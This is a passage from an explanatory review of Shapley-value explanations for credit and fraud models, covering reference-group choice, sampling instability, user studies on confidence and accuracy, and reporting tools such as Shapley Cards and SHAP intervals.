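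Their method also measures how much the model needs a component's information across many texts, whereas people usually ask about a single output. A contrast prompt explains more directly why the model wrote "Mary" and not "John" in one sentence, because it changes the names and keeps the store and the milk. A narrow contrast also has a technical advantage. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that a patching effect includes interactions with other components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations.

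Different replacements suit different questions, as Miller and colleagues argue, but some are poor for any question about how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that replaced activations often fall outside the range a model naturally produces. In constructed examples, such activations caused the network to use pathways it doesn't normally use, while the output still matched the researcher's hypothesis.

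Random noise causes this problem in a real model. Zhang and Nanda added noise to the embedding of the second "John", a method that was once a popular alternative to changing the word. On normal prompts, the name-mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back all of the right name's lead when a real name had replaced "John", but only about half of it when noise had been added. Besides removing the intended information, the noise had damaged other parts of the model's computation.

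## How much do explanations differ in practice, and do they improve decisions?

Two explanations of the same prediction can differ because they use different comparison groups, which changes the question being answered, or because the software drew different samples from the same group, which is noise. These two kinds of difference can look exactly alike. Suppose the lender with eight past applicants uses four of them, chosen at random, as background data. There is a 1 in 70 chance that the sample is exactly the four accepted applicants. In that case, income becomes the main reason for the low score, although its attribution is zero when all eight applicants are used.

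Larger samples make it possible to distinguish sampling noise from the effect of changing the comparison group. As the sample grows, the noise shrinks, but a comparison with accepted applicants still differs from a comparison with all applicants. In Merrick and Taly's Lending Club example, practically all of the difference came from changing the comparison group.

### Five runs of the same explanation

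Hwang and colleagues measured how much explanations vary between draws of 100 background cases, a common sample size. They trained three kinds of tree-based model and two kinds of neural network on each of four datasets, which covered German loan applicants, diabetes, American incomes and credit defaults. Then they kept each model fixed and explained every test case five times, drawing new background data each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each case.

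Most people read only the first few reasons, so the main measure looks at the three features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs. If $A$ and $B$ are the top-three sets from two runs, the distance between them is

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard distance between two sets of top-three features is 0 if the sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three differ. Hwang and colleagues counted the pairs whose distance exceeded a threshold taken from simulated random rankings. The threshold was below 0.5, so in effect they counted every pair in which at least one feature differed.

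With FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, the top three features changed in 28% of pairs for the German loans, 30% for diabetes, 24% for incomes and 49% for credit defaults. The leading feature rarely changed in the two smallest datasets, differing in 4% of pairs for the German loans and 6% for diabetes. For credit defaults it changed in 43% of pairs, and in about two-thirds of cases the five runs did not all produce the same leading feature.

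The attributions themselves hardly changed. When Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between whole sets of attributions, it almost never exceeded the corresponding threshold. Several features often have nearly equal attributions, so a tiny change can reorder them. An analyst who sees values of 0.050 and 0.055 can recognize a near tie, but a customer who receives only a list of reasons can't tell that two of them were so close.

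In an extreme case, the model gave a German applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk, but the top three reasons changed completely between two runs. In one run they were the credit amount, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan. In the other they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. Over the five runs, the attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. The median German case was much more stable, with three features that reached the top three in at least four runs. Still, this applicant shows that an explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is confident.

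Some of the noise does not come from the comparison group. The German data have 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, of which the program tried at most 1,024. Even with all 790 training cases as the background, the neural networks' top three changed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs. The other three datasets have at most ten features, so the program could use every subset, and the background sample probably causes the noise there. Retraining the model also adds variation, and in the two small datasets it generally changed the explanations more than a new background did.

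### Larger backgrounds and compressed ones

The usual advice is to use more background data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested one dataset and one model and found that larger backgrounds gave steadier attributions and rankings. They recommended using as much data as possible, even the whole training set. The newer results mostly support this advice. Going from 100 to 1,600 background cases cut the rate for credit defaults from 49% to 19%, and using all 313 training cases for diabetes brought it to about zero. However, large backgrounds can take too long to compute. Even with only 100 background cases, a single run explaining the 9,000 credit-default test cases took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

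Yuan and colleagues also wanted the background to represent the complete dataset. That suits someone who wants a comparison with everybody, but not a refused applicant who wants a comparison with the people who were accepted. *RelShap* claims that it hardly matters whether the reference data are the training set or the full dataset, provided the two have the same distribution. This should be true with enough data, because both define the same comparison group, but two samples of only 100 cases from the same distribution can produce different reasons.

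Summarising the training data with k-means clustering reduces computation and gives almost the same explanation on repeated runs, but it can change which three features rank highest. The method divides the data into, say, 100 clusters and represents each by its centre, weighted by the number of cases in it. Hwang and colleagues compared these explanations with ones that used the full training data. For credit defaults, the top three features differed in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the type of model. The decision tree gives the most reliable test, because for some neural networks the two sets of results came from runs whose outputs did not quite match. For the tree, clustering changed the top three in 89% of comparisons and plain random sampling in 6%.

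The product model from earlier shows why. Replacing the references (0, 2) and (2, 0) with their centre, (1, 1), lowers each feature's attribution from 2 to 1.5 in every run. Clustering removes the noise by changing the comparison group. This would do no harm in a linear model, because weighted centres keep the feature averages the same (apart from rounding), but few people need SHAP's sampling for a linear model. Hwang and colleagues therefore treat the clustered background as a different target, not simply as a worse estimate of the old one. A bank could defend a comparison with 100 typical profiles, as long as it didn't describe them as its customers.

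### Eight references for the same cases

Researchers at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, and the University of Porto tested whether these differences matter to users. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews, deciding in each whether the case was a risk. Five were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well. The cases came from five datasets covering card payments, German loans, home equity credit, incomes and health in pregnancy. The risk scores came from two models, a logistic regression and a collection of decision trees.

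Participants could see the score and the case's data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The chart used one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed only in how they filled in left-out features. The layout was the same for all eight, and participants did not know which version they had.

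The researchers analysed the reviews with mixed-effects models, which allow for differences between people and adjust for things like the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. Most results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and one of 1.5 would turn a 50% chance into 60%. Accuracy, confidence and time are relative to reviews without an explanation, while clarity is relative to the average explanation:

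| Source of left-out features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | × 1.16 |
| Mean input | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | × 1.03 |
| Even draws from each feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | × 1.11 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | × 1.01 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | × 1.06 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | × 1.05 |
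| Generated counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | × 1.00 |
| Real cases with chosen predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | × 1.04 |

No version of the explanation reliably made people more accurate, but the estimates are rough and rule out only a dramatic improvement. The highest estimate, an odds ratio of 1.19, has a standard error of 0.23. If participants got 70% of cases right without an explanation, their true accuracy with one could be anywhere from about 65% to 80%, so a modest improvement remains possible.

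Confidence rose in every row, although the rise in the third row is too small to mean anything. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues name the conditional, counterfactual and mean-input versions as those that substantially inflated it. They also conclude that the version used didn't meaningfully affect review time. That seems right for the slowest reviews, but the all-zero baseline lengthened the median review by 16%, more than three times the standard error. Participants also found this version the most confusing, which is another reason not to use zeros for tabular data.

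Computed faithfulness scores, which themselves depend on a baseline, did not predict people's ratings of clarity or confidence. People tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although designers often assume that people find short explanations easier.

### How the outcome-based references did

The last two rows cover references chosen by their predictions, and participants reacted to the two kinds very differently. Real cases with chosen predictions work like Merrick and Taly's accepted applicants. Participants found the resulting explanations confusing, even though they had the best insertion score of the eight. Generated counterfactuals resemble the references in Counterfactual SHAP, except that a program creates them. Participants rated these explanations fairly well for clarity and showed one of the largest increases in confidence.

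The system used a neural network to estimate all the attributions quickly instead of calculating them afresh. The network's leading feature matched that of a much fuller calculation 90% of the time for real cases, but only 53% of the time for generated counterfactuals. Participants therefore felt more confident with explanations that often gave the wrong main reason for that reference. The study cannot show whether generated counterfactuals make better references than real people, but it supports the broader concern about confidence raised in the paper.

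The blinding causes another difficulty, because a reviewer who isn't told that the chart compares this payment with payments the model considers safe will probably read it as a comparison with ordinary payments. A reference that answers a specific question could easily confuse someone who doesn't know the question. The experiment compares eight unlabelled references, so it can't show how a labelled one would do.

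### Does more confidence mean more mistakes?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Their results make this a reasonable concern but don't show that it occurred, because they measured accuracy, time, confidence and clarity, and people can feel more confident without following more bad advice.

Other recent experiments did not find the rise in confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who took advice from an AI system rated their confidence at 5.78 out of 7 without explanations, 5.78 with one kind of explanation, and 5.70 with another. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with AI advice. Explanations about fairness did not significantly change their confidence or their agreement with the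 AI, which was 59% without explanations and 57% with them. These explanations weren't Shapley values, so the results don't contradict Feedzai's, but they are evidence against a general rule that explanations make people overconfident.

Whether explanations improve accuracy also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people visual puzzles and showed them first the AI's answer and then an explanation. The answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation raised confidence, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%. On logic questions from the American law school entrance test, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's reasoning got 72.5%. The AI alone got 60%.

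This is probably because people can check a written argument about a logic question for themselves. A chart of attributions gives a fraud reviewer much less to check, because it describes how the model reached its score, not whether the payment was fraudulent. Guo and colleagues proved that an ideal user who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, and Feedzai's participants saw both. The model's error (odds ratio 0.19) affected their accuracy much more than any explanation did. Changing the reference could hardly have helped them tell when the score was wrong.

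### What an average over users can hide

A reference might still help the people whose question it answers. Suppose one version raises accuracy from 70% to 80% for a fifth of reviewers and does nothing for the rest. Average accuracy then rises by only 2 percentage points. If the 3,735 reviews were spread evenly over eight versions and a control, each condition would have about 415, and chance alone would typically move the difference between two conditions by about 3 points. The experiment could not have detected this gain, and it could also have missed some harm to people who got the wrong comparison.

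To find out, researchers would have to record what each person wants to know, then randomly assign a matching or mismatched reference. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) came close to this design in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, but they varied the foil rather than a group of cases. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for invented people, with help from an AI that was right about 71% of the time. Some participants saw only the reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw why it was better than an alternative, which was a random exercise, the exercise predicted by a model of ordinary people's choices, or the participant's own first choice.

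While the AI was helping, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. Afterwards, participants did five more tasks alone:

| Earlier help | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

The predicted foil clearly taught people more than one-sided reasons did. A study of immediate accuracy, such as Feedzai's, would miss this benefit. The evidence that the foil has to match the person's question is weaker. The predicted foil's advantage over a random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise was a sensible suggestion. Using the participant's own choice as the foil did no better than using the predicted one, although it should have matched their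 question perfectly. People who had the AI criticise their own choice also felt less competent and less free. How much participants learned was unrelated to how competent they felt, so asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for testing them.

### Reviewers and applicants

Feedzai's participants judged other people's cases. A loan applicant wants the loan, and judging the risk correctly would not secure it. The evidence on people in the applicant's position is mostly about which explanations they like.

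*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) reports a survey of 698 Americans who imagined receiving one of six automated decisions. Each person ranked six written explanations. One gave a full list of causes with no comparison. The others compared the person with their own past, a hypothetically changed version of themselves, someone with the opposite outcome, or similar people with the same outcome (in a short and a long version). Overall, people preferred the full list of causes. After a loan refusal, however, they preferred the hypothetical change and the person with the opposite outcome, which fits the idea that refused applicants want their case compared with a successful one. The short comparison with similar people ranked last overall, which is unsurprising because there is little to explain when the outcomes are the same.

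People also disagreed about whether they wanted to be compared with others at all. Among those who wrote about it, 17 liked comparisons with typical or similar people, 14 disliked any comparison with others, and six wanted to be compared with someone who had the opposite outcome. No single comparison group would have pleased everybody, although the numbers are small and the explanations differed in length as well as in their comparisons.

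Differences in participants' roles may explain some apparently conflicting results. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants who assessed loan applications with an AI's help understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reviews studies in which people found counterfactuals easier to act on, especially after an unfavourable decision. It adds that a counterfactual that doesn't fit the person's needs may be worse than a list of features.

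A single counterfactual has the same weakness as a single reference, because it describes only one way to be different. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, therefore tested ranges of values. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's prediction and either no explanation, feature importance scores, one counterfactual or a counterfactual range for each feature. Compared with no explanation, only the ranges made the estimates more accurate, and only the ranges led people to let the AI decide more often. Röber and colleagues call this a clear superiority, but that overstates the result, because the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. None of them made people better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house.

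For applicants, a better test would be whether they can find a change that works and that they are willing to make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people give features their own weights when choosing among counterfactuals, and reject any option that pushes a feature past a limit they consider acceptable. Albini's simulated applicants had no such weights or limits. A lender could ask applicants for their limits before choosing references, and leave out accepted customers whom the applicant could never come to resemble.

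## What should be reported so that others can check an explanation?

A lender that chooses the comparison group can often choose which reasons it gives for a decision. The lender with eight past applicants could blame its refusal on debts, income or time in the job, depending on which past applicants it used for comparison. An applicant who saw only one of these explanations couldn't tell that the others were possible.

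*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) separates cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient want different things. A bank that expects a customer to contest a refusal has little reason to offer the explanation that would help the customer most. In one of the paper's invented examples, changing the comparison group from everybody to the members of one group moves almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) shows that someone can choose a background sample that makes a model's reliance on a sensitive feature appear small. Reporting the comparison group lets other people see the choice and try a different one, although the explainer may still have an incentive to choose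 a favorable one.

### The Shapley Card

Pliatsika proposes attaching a short form, the Shapley Card, to every explanation. The idea comes from model cards, which are standard summaries that developers publish alongside a model. The Shapley Card has eight fields, and for the refused applicant it might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To tell the applicant what separated this application from those that just passed |
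| Case | Income 4, three years in the job, debts of 3 |
| Model | 5 × income + 2 × years − 4 × debts |
| Target | The score (14), not the decision to refuse |
| Reference | The two past applicants who passed with scores of 16 to 19 |
| Features | Income, years in the job and debts, each on its own |
| Assumptions | Marginal filling-in |
| Approximation | None: exact values, both references used |

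The attributions for this card are +2.5 for income, −4 for years in the job and −2 for debts. An adviser could check them by hand. For example, the two references have spent an average of five years in their jobs, so the attribution for years in the job is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The adviser would also notice that the explanation is based on only two people, which nobody could tell from the attributions alone.

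The target and the reference are easy to confuse. For the student with a B+, using A− work as the reference determines which feature values go into the mixtures, while the target determines whether any change of grade counts or only a change to A−. The features field matters too, because *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that the way a programmer divides age into bands can change how important age appears.

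A card is of little use if its entries are vague. Pliatsika intends the purpose field to explain why someone made the explanation, yet she enters only "Local" there in both of her completed cards, and in one she gives the reference only as "Population". A better reference entry would give the number of cases, the dates they cover and the rule used to select them. Without the rule, "accepted applicants" could mean people the lender accepted at the time or people its current model would accept. The card should also record whether the lender chose the group before seeing any attributions, and which other groups it tried.

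Some researchers would prefer one standard configuration, which would spare readers the details and make explanations easier to compare. Pliatsika replies that a standard configuration would also determine which question the explanation answers, and that may not be the question the person asked. This is a good reply, but a standard set by someone other than the lender has an advantage over the card, because the lender can't choose the configuration.

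### A checklist for other methods

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist that also covers methods such as Integrated Gradients and LIME. Five of the items bear on the reference:

| Item | What to report | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| R3 | The baseline or reference distribution | A comparison with everybody when the applicant asked about accepted people |
| R4 | How the method fills in left-out features | Credit given to a feature that the model ignores |
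| R5 | The path, or how the program samples subsets of features | An effect of the path mistaken for an effect of the baseline |
| R7 | Sample sizes, random seeds and uncertainty | Reasons that would change with a new draw of references |
| R10 | Known weaknesses of the method in this setting | Impossible mixtures caused by correlated features |

The other items cover the model and its output, the features, the axioms, sanity checks, and tests of faithfulness or stability. None of the ten covers who wanted the explanation or why, so the card's purpose field adds new information.

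A problem with the reference is easy to miss, as their own worked example shows. It explains a credit-risk model using 1,000 people from the training data as references, then reports under R7 that there is no sampling error because the computation was exact. The computation is exact for those 1,000 people, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions. The entry is right only if those 1,000 people are the whole comparison group, not a sample from it.

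The same survey gives a sensible procedure for comparing two explanations that disagree. The analyst first checks that both explain the same output with the same features, then compares their references and how they fill in features, and finally measures the approximation error in each. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a substantive disagreement between the methods. People outside the lender can follow this procedure only if both explanations come with the information in the table.

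### The precision of the average

Merrick and Taly report average attributions with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how much an average might change with a new sample of references. The interval can also account for the error from sampling feature orders, if the program draws the orders independently of the references and its estimates are right on average.

In one model of bicycle rentals, using the full test set instead of 100 references narrowed the interval for the hour of the day from 51 rentals wide to about 5. The interval for whether the day was a working day ran from −1 to 12 with 100 references and from 0.6 to 2.0 with the full test set. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many references.

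The wider interval for the hour implies that the individual comparisons had a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. A report should give this standard deviation as well as the interval, because the interval shows only how precise the average is.

The interval also depends on whom the references represent. Income had an attribution of −7.5 against the four accepted applicants. That figure has no sampling error if those four are the entire comparison group. If they represent everyone the lender would accept, the interval runs from about −19 to +4, and even that understates the uncertainty because there are only four cases.

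Researchers seldom report such figures. In a survey of medical papers that used SHAP, *CLE-SH* (2024) found only one that applied any statistics to its SHAP values, and that paper did not use the statistics to validate its results.

### Ranges over plausible populations

A confidence interval assumes that the references come from the right population, but a lender opening in a new region may know only roughly how common each trait is there. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) proposes reporting a SHAP interval, the full range of values an attribution can take over a set of plausible reference distributions.

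Their small example has three yes-or-no features. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at most one of three warning signs, and the applicant to explain has none. If the signs are independent and occur with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the attribution for not having the third sign is

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{6}\,p_3\,(3p_1 + 3p_2 - 4p_1p_2).$$

Suppose the first two probabilities are ½ and the lender knows only that the third lies between ¼ and ¾. Then $\phi_3$ ranges from 0.08 to 0.25, while $\phi_1$ ranges from 0.15 to 0.19. The third sign matters less than the first at one end of this range and more at the other, so the lender can't say which of the two helped the applicant more.

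If a SHAP interval includes both negative and positive values, the feature counts against the person relative to some plausible populations and in their favour relative to others. In the linear lending model, income's attribution for the refused applicant is 5 × (4 − average income). If the lender knows only that the average income of accepted applicants is between 3.5 and 5.5, the interval runs from −7.5 to +2.5. Giving income as a reason for the refusal would be unsafe until the lender had better data.

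The range of possible attributions is easy to find for a linear model but can be very hard to find for others. In the setting Cifuentes and colleagues study, the extremes occur where each probability is at its lowest or highest plausible value. Eight features give 256 such combinations, and twenty give more than a million. The researchers prove that deciding whether an attribution can reach a given level is NP-complete even for decision trees, so no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether its sign can change is just as hard. If the probabilities are fixed, though, a program can compute a tree's attributions quickly.

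A test of the method used a decision tree for Californian house prices, with eight features and 20 randomly chosen cases. Each probability was estimated from five samples of the data. When each sample held 6.4% of the records, or about 1,300, the top three features still depended on the distribution in 4 of the 20 cases. When each sample held 12.8%, the complete ranking still depended on it in 10 cases.

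The order of two features can be certain even when their intervals overlap. In one case, the interval for housing age overlapped those of three other features, but housing age ranked above all three at every corner of the box.

The method so far handles only yes-or-no features that are independent of one another, so the researchers had to split income and the other numerical features at their averages. The analyst also has to choose the size of the box. The researchers extended theirs one standard deviation either side of each estimate, and a wider box would have produced wider intervals. A lender could choose a narrow box to make its reasons look more certain, so it should report the size it chose as well.

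### What an outsider can verify

A lender could also fill in a card falsely. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked whether customers could detect made-up explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they received. The explanations they studied describe the model's behaviour in a small region around one customer, so checking one requires other customers in the same region. With many features, the region may contain almost nobody else. They conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Their proof covers methods such as LIME but not Shapley values, although outsiders who can't run the model generally can't recompute a Shapley value either.

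*ExpProof* (2025) offers a partial solution for organisations that want to keep their models secret. The organisation commits to a model cryptographically, then proves that it computed each explanation with that model and a predefined algorithm. The proof would expose a lender that altered its attributions or used a different model for some customers, but it wouldn't show that the predefined settings suited the customer's question.

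Bordt and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that an examiner with access to the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly, because even with complete access to the code and data, the examiner would have no "correct" explanation to check them against. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, as the example of the refused district showed. But it goes too far as an argument against disclosure, because once a card specifies the model, target, features, reference and filling-in, the Shapley value is a definite number, and an examiner can check whether the lender reported it correctly.

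The examiner still can't tell from the number whether the lender should have used that group. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine this problem in a procedure that an American bank proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The procedure ranks possible notices of a fixed length by their average contribution, measured with Shapley values. They find that the form of the notice, the legal rules and the purpose of disclosure support some of the procedure's choices, but that its mathematical properties don't settle the others. A lender should therefore add a sentence to the reference field explaining why the group fits the purpose, so that a regulator can dispute the reasoning.

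### What an applicant can use

Few applicants would understand an entry such as "marginal filling-in". Even trained readers misinterpret attributions. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged the interpretation of the results problematic in 42.5% of them. Some of those papers treated a positive attribution as evidence that the feature promotes the outcome in the real world.

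Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want the provider to interpret the explanation. Their card for a refused loan advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old). It adds that the advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, that housing makes no difference, and that a change of job might. To write such a card, the provider has to examine how the model behaves around the suggested change.

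The lender in the running example could do the same in two sentences: "You have spent two fewer years in your job than the applicants who only just passed. One more year would be enough if your income and debts stay the same." The first sentence names the comparison group, and the second comes from running the model. An applicant can use both sentences without seeing the eight fields, but an adviser would want the full card.

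A program could produce both versions from one record. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes a prototype that stores the evidence for each prediction in a machine-readable file and writes different accounts for different audiences. The paper lists the attributions and a profile of the reader among the file's contents, but not the comparison group, which would have to be added.

Showing every applicant several comparisons would be more open but might not be clearer. The refused applicant would receive three charts with three different main reasons and could reasonably ask which one was true. It seems better for the letter to give the comparison that fits the applicant's question and offer the others on request, though this too needs testing.

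None of these tools is established practice. Pliatsika calls her card "only a starting point", and Sarpong and Commey present their checklist as a proposal. Günther and colleagues support their cards with mathematical guarantees, two worked examples and a legal analysis, but report no trial on applicants. SHAP intervals have had one small test, which measured how much rankings varied but not whether the intervals helped anyone. A useful trial would give auditors explanations with and without cards, some using badly chosen comparison groups, and count how many of those the auditors caught.
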